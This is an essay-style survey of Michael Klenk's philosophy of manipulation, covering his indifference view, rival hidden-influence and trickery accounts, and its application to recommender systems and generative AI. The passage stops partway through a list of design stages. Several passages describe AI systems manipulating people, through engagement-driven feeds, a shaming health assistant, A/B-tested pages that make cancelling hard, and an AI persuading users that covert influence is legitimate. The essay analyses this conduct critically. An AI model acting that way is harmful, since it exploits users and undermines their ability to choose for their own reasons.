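# Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, online and by AI

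## What counts as manipulation, and Klenk's first answer (to 2020)

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation, a form of influence, from both giving people reasons and forcing them. Michael Klenk, professor of practical philosophy at the University of Technology Nuremberg, studies what makes influence manipulative, particularly influence by software.

TikTok's "For You" feed uses a recommender system, software that selects which videos a user sees. In November 2026 the European Commission announced, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, that this system appears to breach the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, because of a "rabbit hole effect". In February the Commission had already objected to the app's infinite scroll, which in its view could push people into "autopilot mode". A TikTok spokesperson called that description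 "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The dispute is about harm and compulsion, and it could be resolved in favour of either side without settling whether the feed manipulates anyone.

Klenk calls his answer the indifference view, for instance in the Cardiff University blog post *Rethinking Manipulation*. On this view, a feed manipulates people if it selects videos for their effect on viewing time and not to show viewers reasons to watch them. It doesn't matter whether the viewers know this or whether anyone at the company means them harm.

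### Between persuasion and coercion

Rationally persuading someone means offering reasons that the person can weigh. Coercing someone means narrowing their options until the only sensible one left is the one the coercer wants. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define the two in roughly this way and add that both are open, meaning that people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them.

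Much influence is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Robert Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), retells an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor wants a patient to take a necessary drug. The doctor could argue for it or compel the patient to take it. But the doctor could also make clear that he or she would be upset by a refusal, and the patient, intimidated and still unconvinced, might give in for the sake of the relationship. Faden and her co-authors call such in-between cases manipulation.

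This suggests a scale of pressure, on which persuasion exerts none, coercion exerts the most, and manipulation falls in the middle. Another version of the scale measures how much autonomy the target keeps. In *Online manipulation*, a survey of the field, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) report the common view that the target of manipulation still acts voluntarily. They also cite Marcia Baron's suggestion that manipulation can become so strong that it is indistinguishable from coercion.

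The scale places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion but doesn't define it, because other kinds of influence fall there too. Noggle's example is dressing up for a job interview. The applicant wants to make an impression, but wearing a good suit on one day is very little evidence of what they are like the rest of the year, so it isn't rational persuasion. It doesn't put the interviewer under pressure either. If manipulation were any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion, every applicant who dressed up would be a manipulator. Noggle finds that odd, especially if the word implies blame. One could accept this result and use the word without implying blame, but he replies that we would still want to know which manipulations are wrong.

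(Noggle aims the example at a slightly different target, the idea that manipulation is any non-rational influence. It works just as well here.)

Jongepier and Klenk also object that defining manipulation by elimination relies on good accounts of persuasion and coercion, and they think philosophers understand neither very well as a type of influence. Adding deception doesn't obviously help. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), Shlomo Cohen reviews attempts to build a theory of manipulation from persuasion, deception and coercion, and finds none of them good.

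### The rival accounts

A theory of manipulation therefore has to name something more, which for Susser and colleagues is concealment. On their hidden-influence view, manipulators steer people's decisions in ways those people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria and adding a nutrition label are both nudges, meaning that they change how options are presented to steer choice without removing any. By the hidden-influence standard, only the food placement is plausibly manipulative.

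Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to deliberate. A subliminal "Drink Coke" message would do this if such messages worked the way popular stories say they do.

On Noggle's own trickery view, which he set out in 1996, manipulators try to lead people into error by making their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief ought to be true, for example, and a feeling ought to fit the situation. The stock example is Iago, who works Othello into baseless jealousy. In 2025 Noggle extended the idea to pressure, arguing that someone who gives in to nagging against their better judgement is also making a mistake.

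On the vulnerability view, manipulators exploit a weakness in their target. Joel Rudinow proposed a version in 1978, and Susser and colleagues include both exploiting vulnerabilities and concealment in their definition. They mention internal Facebook documents, which an Australian newspaper exposed in 2017, about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers feel insecure. Facebook said it never used the information to target advertisements. A firm that did time its advertisements to those moments would be a clear case of manipulation on this view.

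Some writers on digital ethics list several marks of manipulation, such as concealment, harm and loss of autonomy, without choosing one as its definition. They count an influence as manipulative if it shows some or all of these marks. An undisclosed advertisement might then qualify because it is hidden, and an open guilt trip because it is harmful. In the Cardiff University blog post *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), Klenk calls this the "laundry list" approach and cites Botes and Ienca as examples.

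### Klenk's career

Before he turned to manipulation, Klenk studied moral knowledge and what evolutionary explanations of morality imply for ethics, according to his profile at 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities. He worked as a management consultant in Munich, then took his doctorate at Utrecht (2014-18). He was a postdoctoral researcher at TU Delft in 2018-19, spent a fellowship year at Stanford and St Gallen, and was assistant professor at Delft from 2020 until he moved to Nuremberg in 2026. TU Delft's *Manipulation and the ethics of generative AI* connects his interest in manipulation with the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a firm used Facebook data to target political campaigns. The word "manipulation" was all over the news, but philosophers had hardly discussed it. Klenk also contributed to guidelines on trustworthy public communication for the European Commission's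 Joint Research Centre in 2021-22, and from 2022 to 2026 he sat on the board that advises the city of Rotterdam on its use of algorithms.

### "Directed but careless influence"

Klenk's first answer, in the 2020 book chapter *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, is that manipulative action is "directed but careless influence". He states two conditions for a manipulator M and a target S.

- M aims to have S exhibit some behaviour *b* through some method *m*.
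- M disregards whether *m* reveals to S whatever reasons there may be for *b*.

Klenk evidently takes these conditions to be sufficient as well as necessary. He introduces them with "only if", which by itself makes them just necessary, but he goes on to call anyone who meets them manipulative.

In *(Online) Manipulation* (2021-22), Klenk shortened the formula to "careless influence". "Careless" is slightly misleading, because a manipulator may choose the method with great skill but makes no effort to let the target see the reasons for going along. Klenk's typical manipulator wants a certain behaviour, picks a method to bring it about, and would have picked the same method even if it had shown the target no reasons at all.

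Klenk tries the definition on three cases and counts all of them as manipulative. An advertising manager commissions a video clip suggesting that a detergent cleans better than others, though there is no evidence that it does. A school board rearranges the cafeteria so that pupils pick healthier food. A mother promises her son Daniel chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. The pupils and Daniel probably have good reasons to do what the adults want, and the adults may care a great deal about those reasons, but they did not choose their methods to reveal those reasons. The bedtime case seems the weakest, since a promise of chocolate is itself a reason to go to bed, and the mother states it openly. Klenk must mean that she shows Daniel none of the reasons he had before she made the offer.

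By contrast, telling a smoker to stop because all the experts agree that smoking causes cancer is persuasion. The speaker intends the remark to convey a reason, even without laying out the evidence.

In a footnote Klenk compares the account with Harry Frankfurt's analysis of "bullshit". Frankfurt's liar pays attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it, whereas the bullshitter says whatever serves his purpose and doesn't care whether it is true. Klenk extends this indifference from speech to every kind of influence, and from truth to reasons. His manipulator need not want anyone to make a mistake, which is the main difference from Noggle, whose manipulator is more like the liar and aims to lead the target into error.

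The definition covers what makes an influencer's action manipulative, but not what makes the resulting behaviour manipulated. Someone can act manipulatively even if the attempt fails completely. The definition is also very broad, as Klenk admits. Wearing a suit to an interview plausibly falls under it, unless the applicant means the suit as evidence of something. Klenk accepts this breadth because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. He claims only that it is somewhat worse, other things being equal, than a method that reveals reasons, so one should use such a method if it would be as effective and as safe.

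### Why software might be careless by necessity

Klenk develops most of this to support a claim about machines. He borrows a model from Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman (2018), who treat a system such as Facebook's news feed as a player in a repeated game. The system picks an action, such as which item to show, and the user responds. The response gives the system information about the user and determines how much reward the system gets. The cycle repeats, and the system learns. Klenk argues that if the reward depends on the probability of a click, the system aims at engagement, so its influence is directed. He still has to show that the influence is careless.

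One argument is that the aim of maximising engagement displaces the aim of revealing reasons. Klenk considers an apparent exception, the nutrition app Cronometer, which emails its customers that most users who log an activity in their first week go on using the app. This seems to give people a reason, but Klenk says that if the app sends the message because messages of this sort work best, its aim is to make the behaviour likely, and the reason is incidental. Burr objected that a system might reveal reasons to win users' trust. Klenk grants this but answers that the system would still not be revealing them as an end in itself.

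That answer is hard to reconcile with the definition. A system that gives reasons because they build trust does not disregard whether its method reveals reasons, since it relies on revealing them. To count such a system as manipulative, Klenk needs to require that the influencer care about revealing reasons for its own sake, which is a stronger requirement than the one he wrote down.

His other argument is meant to be a priori. Software of this kind works with correlations. It may register that users between 25 and 30 are often interested in travel and like new experiences, and predict that a trip will appeal to them. But a person's reasons differ from their present desires. Realists about reasons think that reasons exist independently of what anyone wants, and current subjectivists count only "considered" desires. On either theory, nobody can infer a person's reasons from their behaviour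 or from that of similar people. So a system that has only such correlations does not grasp reasons. It cannot aim to reveal what it does not grasp, so whenever it tries to get people to do something, it does so carelessly.

Klenk puts the conclusion cautiously, as something there is reason to suspect, and I​ think the caution is warranted.

The argument is less a priori than its label suggests, because its premise that software deals only in correlations describes how certain systems work. It applies to other systems only as far as that description fits them. The argument also makes it very easy to count as careless. A dog that begs at the table wants food and has no grasp of its owner's reasons, so it would necessarily count as manipulating its owner.

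Another objection is that software has no intentions. Klenk replies that intention-like states, such as the aim a system optimises for, are enough. He acknowledges that few studies had examined what the systems or their designers aim at, as opposed to what happens to users, and he relies on an inference from the advertising business model of companies like Facebook and Google.

### Does manipulation reduce autonomy?

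Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation harms people by undermining their autonomy, because it can lead them to pursue ends they have not chosen and to act for reasons that are not authentically their own. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and the Stanford communication researcher Jeff Hancock (2019) argue that a loss of autonomy doesn't follow from the concept of manipulation, though they don't deny that online technology influences people and may manipulate them. A bachelor is unmarried by definition, but one has to check whether a given bottle is plastic, even though many are. Klenk and Hancock argue that, in the same way, one has to check whether a given case of manipulation undermines autonomy.

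Their counterexample is an imaginary app, Breakthrough, which helps users free themselves from convention. It reminds them of their goals, points out where social expectations have shaped their choices, and prompts them to reconsider in light of good reasons. Cordula uses it avidly, drops several old friends whose company now seems merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon. She endorses all of it on reflection and responds well to reasons, so she is autonomous on the leading theories, but Klenk and Hancock say she seems manipulated.

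Klenk and Hancock's judgement about Cordula is questionable, because it rests on what they call a "nagging sense" that she has given up too much of her life to the app. By the definition in Klenk's chapter, Breakthrough also looks like a poor candidate for manipulation, since much of its purpose is to show users their reasons. Their more general argument doesn't depend on Cordula. Whenever someone endorses an action on reflection, we can ask how they came to endorse it, then how they came to accept the grounds for endorsing it, and so on. Manipulation could have entered at any point. If autonomy required a history free of manipulation, hardly anyone would be autonomous, so any workable theory of autonomy has to allow for some manipulation. Klenk and Hancock conclude that whether online manipulation deprives people of their autonomy is a question for empirical research.

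This is in tension with the 2020 chapter, where Klenk says that manipulative software is bad for well-being because it reduces autonomy. The two are strictly consistent, since the chapter claims only that manipulation *generally* has this effect. But Klenk supports that claim mostly by inference. He argues that manipulators don't try to reveal reasons, so their targets will have less opportunity to assess their reasons and will therefore be less autonomous. The first step is not secure, because his definition is about what the influencer aims at, and he allows that a careless influencer may reveal the target's reasons by accident. How often that happens on a news feed is the kind of question that he and Hancock said researchers would have to investigate.

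## The argument that manipulation is careless, not hidden, influence (2021-2022)

After the 2020 chapter, Klenk published *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, online in April 2021 and in print in 2022. In it, he argues against the most popular rival to his account, the hidden-influence view, whose central claim he calls the "covertness thesis".

According to the thesis, all manipulation is hidden, but some hidden influence isn't manipulation. For example, a nurse who assists at an operation affects the patient without the patient noticing, but doesn't manipulate anyone. Susser and colleagues, whose version Klenk mostly discusses, also say that manipulation has strictly speaking succeeded only if the target is unaware of it. The Trojan horse was manipulation partly because the Trojans fell for it. If they had looked inside, the Greeks would only have attempted to manipulate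 them.

### What the hidden-influence view explains

The view fits the popular image of the manipulator as a puppeteer. It also helps explain the worry about online technology, since critics often stress how subtly software influences people. But according to Klenk, its main advantage is that it avoids what he calls the "demarcation dilemma".

Suppose that coercion takes away a person's agency, which is why we often excuse what people do under coercion. If a target can see what a manipulator is doing, there seem to be two possibilities. The target may go along willingly, in which case it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence. Or the target may go along unwillingly, in which case he or she isn't really acting, and we should call the influence coercion. Either way, there is nothing left for "manipulation" to refer to. The problem doesn't arise if manipulation is always hidden, because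 the target never gets the chance to knowingly accept or resist it.

The dilemma is weaker than Klenk suggests. People often do things reluctantly, out of guilt for instance, without being coerced, and he concedes in a footnote that even a coerced person still acts in a limited sense. The first possibility is a problem only if manipulation must have something wrong with it, which Klenk denies. Still, anyone who gives up the hidden-influence view needs another way to tell manipulation from coercion.

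### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk's first counterexample comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York City, which her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. Over a weekend together he keeps saying things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she ought to feel guilty for worrying her parents so much. She does, and cancels the trip. Klenk adds that even if Janice knew exactly why Mike was doing this, and even if Mike admitted it, she would probably still cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes guilt trips, nagging and open threats to sulk among the tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation.

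In Klenk's own example, Zaire works in online marketing and is an expert in behavioural targeting, which means choosing advertisements based on what people do online. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She had no plans to have children and hadn't concerned herself with the topic. She knows perfectly well what the marketers are doing and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

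The other three cases are similar:

- Moti Gorin describes a worker who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will lose a promotion.
- In a wartime case from Krstić and Saville, Japanese propagandists promise to treat African American defectors well, and although those soldiers know it is a trick, the promise creates so much distrust that the army withdraws their units.
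- Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to push her emotional buttons, but she still comes away more resentful of the media and the left.

Susser and colleagues answer such cases by suggesting that an open guilt trip is usually a covert one that failed. Once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other when they decide what to do. This explanation doesn't fit Mike, who isn't trying to conceal anything. Zaire's case is less clear, because she knows that advertisers are targeting her but perhaps not how the advertisements work on her feelings, so part of the influence may be hidden after all. Klenk anticipates this reply and says it won't work for the propaganda or for Marianne. But Marianne seems to be in much the same position as Zaire, and the propaganda depends on white soldiers not knowing what their Black comrades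 know. Janice and the recovering alcoholic are the most convincing counterexamples.

Klenk also points out that people sometimes find open manipulation especially offensive. Allen Wood, writing about advertisements that manipulate without deceiving, calls this "more appalling than reassuring". If manipulation were hidden by definition, Wood would be misusing the word, which Klenk finds implausible.

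### When the victim notices

Klenk doesn't want to rely only on intuitions about cases, so he also argues from a consequence of the hidden-influence view, which is that influence isn't manipulation if the target discovers it. A car salesperson might appeal to a buyer's pride by asking what the buyer's colleagues would think of the car. On the hidden-influence view, this isn't manipulation if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesperson does exactly the same thing either way.

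Klenk objects that whether someone manipulates should depend on what that person does, not on how the target reacts or whether the target gets lucky. He also thinks targets who could uncover the influence would plausibly have a duty to do so, which would make manipulation partly the victim's moral failing. Finally, he worries that the hidden-influence view would encourage governments to think they could solve the problem by teaching the public to spot manipulation, which they would find easier than restraining the manipulators. He repeats the point about shifting responsibility to victims in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023).

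These arguments aren't decisive. A lie deceives only if someone believes it, but that doesn't make the deception the victim's fault. Being able to prevent a wrong also doesn't always create a duty to prevent it. Susser and colleagues recommend curbing digital surveillance as well as raising awareness. They say that merely telling people they are targets won't neutralise manipulation, because people would need to know who is manipulating them, how and why.

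Klenk considers two replies that defenders of the view could make. One is that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, so the salesperson manipulates whether or not the buyer catches on. Klenk grants that this would solve the conceptual and moral problems, but he says that Susser and colleagues explicitly reject it, and that it would make the actual growth of hidden influence online weaker evidence of manipulation. He seems to be wrong that they reject it. They write that "it is the attempted covertness that is central to manipulation", and mention the target's unawareness as a condition for having *succeeded*.

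The other reply is that hiddenness is a feature of manipulated behaviour, not of manipulative action. Klenk likes this distinction and uses it himself, but he answers that defenders of the hidden-influence view must be talking about manipulative action, because they so often point to the selfish intentions of the people who build the technology.

A defender could combine the two replies by defining manipulative action as an attempt to influence someone covertly, and manipulated behaviour as the result if the attempt succeeds. On this version the salesperson acts manipulatively even if the buyer notices, so Klenk's argument about noticing no longer applies. The cases of open manipulation still count against it, because neither Mike nor Gorin's scheming worker tries to hide the influence. The case against the hidden-influence view therefore depends mostly on such examples, although Klenk says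 it is undesirable to rely on them entirely.

### The definition

Klenk's alternative is a definition of manipulative action. An influencer M sets out to manipulate a target S exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- (a) M's aim is to use a method *m* to get S to do, think or feel *b*.
- (b) M disregards whether *m* reveals to S the "eventually existing reasons" for *b*.

"Eventually existing reasons" means any reasons there may be. The phrase probably comes from the German *eventuell*, "possibly". S might have excellent reasons for *b* or none at all.

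Condition (a) rules out accidental influence. It also extends the 2020 definition, which mentioned only behaviour, to thoughts and feelings. Condition (b) concerns M's readiness to use the same method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk adds that this readiness need not be a conscious thought. As in the 2020 definition, the attempt need not succeed, so the car salesperson can act manipulatively regardless of what the buyer notices.

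In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a manuscript on the same subject, Klenk says that a method reveals reasons if it helps people act on their reasons because they recognise them. A picture or a display of emotion can do this, so revealing reasons doesn't require giving arguments.

An influencer can care about the target's interests and still manipulate them, as the bedtime and cafeteria cases show. Klenk explains that such influencers often choose methods that don't reveal reasons because young children don't yet grasp reasons well, and the designer of a nudge may find that putting salad at eye level works better than explaining its benefits. For Susser and colleagues, a sign explaining the arrangement could matter, since the influence would no longer be hidden. On Klenk's definition, the placement would still be manipulative if the designer chose it only for its effect, while a nutrition label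 chosen to inform people would not be.

Klenk's account differs from that of Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who popularised nudges with the economist Richard Thaler. Sunstein holds that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk thinks this counts too many influences as manipulative, because we often have good reasons for thoughts and feelings that we don't reflect on. Shouting "Look out!" at someone stepping in front of a bus leaves them no time to deliberate, but it reveals a reason to stop.

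Klenk also objects that Sunstein needs a theory of appropriate influence to say how much engagement is sufficient. Klenk's own definition is meant to identify manipulation without moral judgement and leave the question of how wrong it is for later. But it too needs a theory, of what reasons people have and what it takes to reveal them.

Klenk says that his definition gives the right answer in all five of his cases, but he doesn't go through them, and Janice's case is unclear. Her parents' fear is arguably a reason for her to stay at home, and Mike thinks guilt is the appropriate response to it. If he keeps bringing up their fear so that she will appreciate this reason, he doesn't meet condition (b). He is manipulative on Klenk's definition only if he would have said the same things even if they had shown her no reason to stay. He may well have done so, since he goes on about it for a whole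 weekend, but Barnhill's story doesn't settle this.

### The Headspace test

The same kind of test applies to software. The meditation app Headspace sends its users push messages called "Mindful Moments". These messages are manipulative if the designers would have sent them even if the messages had revealed no reasons to be mindful, perhaps because they keep people using the app and that makes money. Otherwise, the messages pass the test.

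In the paper, Klenk asks whether the designers would have chosen the messages if the messages had not revealed reasons, and writes that the messages are manipulative if the answer is "no". He must have meant "yes", because his example is designers who only want to maximise engagement, and they would have sent the messages anyway. In the manuscript, he states the test in the direction that fits his definition, saying it is *not* true of manipulators that they would have chosen another method if theirs had revealed no reasons.

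Even the corrected test misses some cases that Klenk wants to include. Suppose the designers care only about engagement but discover that people open the app only when a message gives them a good reason to meditate. If the messages had revealed no reasons, they would not have worked, and the designers would have dropped them. The test therefore does not count the messages as manipulative. Yet in the Cardiff University blog post, Klenk discusses another of Gorin's examples, a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks this is the best way to win. He says there is a lingering sense that she is acting manipulatively.

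Klenk can count the politician as a manipulator only if he requires influencers to care about revealing reasons for its own sake, as he did when Burr objected that software might reveal reasons in order to win trust. In the manuscript, Klenk says that manipulators never pursue the revealing of reasons "as a final end". But he also says that a marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine can avoid being manipulative without caring about the goals of everyone who sees it. If the marketer chose an informative poster only because such posters sell more medicine, it is hard to see how the marketer differs from the politician.

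### Selling and coercion

Klenk admits that his definition makes much ordinary selling manipulative, because sellers often don't aim to reveal the buyer's reasons. A baker who lets the smell of fresh bread drift into the street to bring in customers would probably count as manipulative. Klenk replies, as he did in 2020, that manipulation need not be wrong.

That reply is consistent, but it has drawbacks. Klenk's case against the hidden-influence view relies on our ordinary judgement that Janice and Zaire are victims of manipulation, and on Wood's moral revulsion at manipulation in the open. We also ordinarily judge that the baker isn't manipulating anyone, yet Klenk asks us to set that judgement aside. A theory can correct common usage, but anyone who corrects it needs to explain why our judgement is reliable in one case and not in the other. If bakeries manipulate people too, knowing that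 something is manipulative is also less help in deciding whether to object to it. In the April 2024 Cardiff University post, Klenk himself says that avoiding an overly broad classification of generative AI systems as manipulative "remains a key challenge".

Klenk's answer to the demarcation dilemma is also broad. He says coercion may be a kind of manipulation that differs from other kinds because it involves force and reduces the target's agency. He adds that nobody has said how to draw the line, only that we need one. But his line depends on force and lost agency rather than carelessness, so someone with a different theory of manipulation could draw the same one.

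It isn't even clear that coercion fits the definition. A robber who says "your money or your life" wants the victim to see a very good reason to hand over the money, and the threat fails if the victim doesn't see it. Klenk recognises this in the manuscript, where he writes that coercers, unlike manipulators, "care a great deal about reasons". He could reply that only the reasons the victim had before the threat count, and that the robber does nothing to reveal those. That restriction is also the best way to make sense of the mother who promises her son chocolate, but the definition as he wrote it doesn't contain it.

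Klenk says he is defending necessary and sufficient conditions, but he closes the paper by calling for more work towards a full list of them. Most likely, he considers the definition of manipulative action complete but still lacks an account of manipulated behaviour, which he says a full theory of manipulation needs. The subtitle says only that manipulation is *always* careless. The baker counts as a manipulator because of Klenk's further claim that careless influence is always manipulation. Klenk could avoid much of the trouble over breadth by giving up that further claim and adding another condition. He evidently didn't want to, since the abstract of a talk he gave in April 2024, Umeå University's *Michael Klenk* (2024), still defines manipulation as "intentional but indifferent influence" and says that this handles all the counterexamples to current accounts.

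### From "careless" to "indifferent"

By then Klenk had changed the name of his view more than once. In the manuscript he speaks of "negligent influence", and in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) of the "negligence account". His example there is Iago, who plans every step of his scheme against Othello but is "utterly negligent" about whether Othello sees his reasons. The word "negligence" has its own drawback. It suggests that the influencer has failed in a duty, but Klenk wanted to leave open whether manipulation is wrong.

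He then settled on "indifference", because, as Klenk explains in a footnote to the 2023 paper, "carelessness" made manipulation sound lazy or unplanned.

The definition also changed between 2021, when the manipulator *disregards* whether the method reveals reasons, and the 2023 paper, which defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective and is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons. The new definition no longer depends on what the influencer would have done otherwise, so it can cover the politician who uses good arguments only to win, provided that "the aim of revealing reasons" means revealing them for their own sake. It is also easier to apply to software without ascribing an attitude such as disregard to anyone.

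## Manipulation by recommender systems and generative AI (2022 onwards)

Klenk's 2021-22 definition describes a manipulator who aims at an effect and disregards whether the method reveals reasons. An advertising manager can do both, but it isn't obvious that a recommender system can. If it can't, the definition covers the people who build and run such systems but not the systems themselves, which may do things nobody planned. Klenk has since approached this problem by asking what it takes to *be* manipulated, and by proposing to judge an influence by its function instead of anyone's intention.

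### Machines without intentions

*The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk, collects 20 chapters on whether online technology manipulates people, how this differs from manipulation by other people, and what it threatens. The topics range from default settings to political advertising aimed at individual voters. In *Introduction and overview of chapters*, Jongepier and Klenk observe that we typically know which person has manipulated us, but that with YouTube videos or personalised search results it may not make sense to ask who did it.

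In one chapter, "Manipulative machines", Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson look for an account of manipulation that doesn't require intention. They start from theories that define manipulation by the kind of influence it is. Anne Barnhill, for example, counts an influence as manipulative if it makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals in ways that typically don't serve that person's interests. Facebook's advertising algorithm can do this by making users want shoes they can't afford.

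But mud can do this too. Jane superstitiously avoids stepping on cracks in the pavement, mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, and becomes anxious for no good reason, yet the mud hasn't manipulated her. Requiring that the influence come from a person doesn't solve the problem. In another case, which also appears in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Daniel sees a stranger who resembles his former partner and suddenly longs to get drunk, as the two of them used to. The stranger hasn't manipulated him either.

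Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that a feature or behaviour is manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in the relevant way is part of the explanation of why it occurs. The mud's effect on Jane doesn't explain why it looks like a crack. But Facebook's algorithm shows an advertisement because the user is likely to click on it, and that likelihood depends on how the advertisement affects the user. They also consider treating "manipulative machines" as a loose but useful way of speaking, and tentatively prefer a third option, changing the concept of manipulation to fit machines better.

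Their condition resembles Klenk's approach, since both depend on why an influence occurs. But for Klenk, an influence is manipulative because the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain it, and it isn't enough that the effect explains the influence.

### Manipulated by an injustice

Klenk's chapter in the book, "Manipulation, injustice, and technology", is about manipulated behaviour, which for him includes beliefs and feelings. He argues that behaviour is manipulated exactly when an injustice explains it "in the relevant sense". Iago wrongs Othello by disregarding his reasons, and this wrong explains why Othello believes that Desdemona is unfaithful. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, it would be tragic but not manipulated. His actual belief would still be manipulated even if it were true, because of how he came by it.

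An injustice can occur without anyone intending it. Klenk's example is what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, in which a group lacks the concepts to make sense of its own experience, as women did before there was a concept of sexual harassment. Technology can also contribute to injustice. Klenk supposes that people are entitled to the truth. On that assumption, if a recommender system makes people more likely to believe falsehoods, and this explains why some of them think the 2020 US election was rigged, their belief is manipulated, whether or not the system has intentions.

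Klenk's definition of manipulative action was supposed to identify manipulation without moral judgement. This account has a different subject, and it also requires moral judgement, because nobody can identify an injustice without it. In the chapter, Klenk also treats manipulative action itself as a moral matter, saying that a manipulator violates a norm of care about revealing reasons, which is an injustice, though perhaps a trivial one.

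In a footnote, Klenk discusses a case suggested by Nathan Wildman, in which Iago and Othello play chess and Iago pretends to attack on one side of the board in order to win on the other. Klenk denies that this is manipulation, because no rule of chess requires players to care whether their opponents see their reasons. But Iago's move is manipulative by the 2021-22 definition, since he wants Othello to defend the wrong side and disregards whether the move reveals any reason to do so. If the absence of a norm can excuse the chess player, it might also excuse the baker who lets the smell of bread drift into the street. Requiring such a norm would narrow the definition, but Klenk did not add this condition to his later versions.

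The injustice account also has a problem with breadth. Robbery is an injustice, and that injustice explains why the victim hands over the money, so on this account the victim's behaviour seems to count as manipulated. Yet in the same chapter Klenk treats coercion as a different form of influence. He also discusses underpasses built so low that they keep some people from reaching a public beach, and concludes that the architecture manipulates those people. It seems more accurate to say that it shuts them out, since it need not change what they think or want.

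Much depends on what "the relevant sense" means. Klenk borrows a case from David Enoch in which a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano, and she develops a passion for playing. Klenk says her passion isn't manipulated, because it would have arisen in similar circumstances without the injustice. But Othello might also have suspected Desdemona if the handkerchief had turned up in the wrong place by accident. Klenk needs to say which circumstances are similar enough, and he admits that a full answer would need more discussion than he gives.

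### Function instead of intention

Even if a recommender system can leave people with manipulated beliefs, whether it acts manipulatively is a further question. Klenk answers it with the functional reading, which judges a means of influence by what it is there to do. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he explains that an influence can be non-accidental without anyone intending it. We can say metaphorically that YouTube's recommender "wants" people to stay on the site, and what the system optimises for supports the metaphor.

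Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, applies this to the next video that a recommender suggests. The suggestion is manipulative if it has the function of getting the user to behave in a certain way but not the function of revealing reasons.

Micah Carroll and colleagues take a similar approach in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), where they describe an AI system's "intent" without making claims about its mind. They use the word for systems that reliably act on an incentive to influence people. They distinguish this from merely having the incentive, which a system may never learn to act on, for instance because it has too little data.

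Carroll and colleagues' distinction is unnecessary on Klenk's functional reading. A broken alarm clock still has the function of waking people, and a recommender built to hold attention still has that function even if its predictions are poor. This fits Klenk's view that a failed attempt can be manipulative. But the distinction is more useful than his reading to a regulator deciding which systems to investigate first.

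### Why not bypassing, lists or trickery?

The 2024 paper is about designing generative AI (software that produces text or images) so that it doesn't manipulate people. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". Designers need a criterion to decide whether this is manipulation, and the criterion they choose affects what they build. For example, if they think of manipulation as hidden influence, they may add disclaimers, which won't necessarily help against guilt trips.

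Klenk argues against defining manipulation as influence that bypasses rationality. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without bypassing anyone's reason, and we often accept what a credible person tells us without thinking about it, though that person usually isn't manipulating us. The credible-person example works only if "bypassing rationality" means bypassing *conscious deliberation*, which is how Klenk interprets it for simplicity. Otherwise, someone could reply that trusting a credible source is a way of responding to reasons. Klenk says that more elaborate interpretations have similar problems, but he leaves the details to Moti Gorin.

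His main example of a list is the definition that Kenton and colleagues proposed in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). As Klenk summarises it, a system manipulates people if it bypasses their rationality, tricks them or puts pressure on them, whether or not it intends to. Kenton and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad, since it could cover a story that plays on the emotions or a joke that briefly misleads the listener. Klenk adds that a list doesn't explain what its items have in common, and that designers would have to say each time which kind of manipulation they are trying to prevent.

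The first complaint is stronger. Under any theory, including Klenk's, designers will need different remedies for hidden influence and for pressure. And if the aim is safety, as it was for Kenton and colleagues, some false alarms may be acceptable.

Klenk finds Noggle's trickery view more promising because it concerns the influencer and not just features of the influence. It works well for a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write messages from a supposed relative in distress. It works less well for automated A/B testing, in which software shows different versions of a web page to different visitors and then adopts the one that performs best. The winning version may make a subscription very hard to cancel. The site's owner only wanted more sales and never intended to trick anyone, so the owner is not a manipulator on the trickery view, but is one on the indifference view, having wanted an effect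 and let the software choose whatever produced it.

This is probably Klenk's best case against Noggle. Noggle could answer that the owner is reckless and the page is misleading, but that we needn't call anyone a manipulator. But the page is there *because* of its effect on visitors, so it is quite unlike an honest mistake that happens to mislead them.

Klenk then divides the design of non-manipulative AI into three stages, which designers are supposed to go through repeatedly:

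- In the conceptual stage, they decide what counts as manipulation, how a system could avoid it, and when it is wrong.
- In the empirical stage, they find out what users and other affected people think. Klenk doesn't want public opinion to settle the definition, since an AI system might persuade its users that covert influence is perfectly legitimate.
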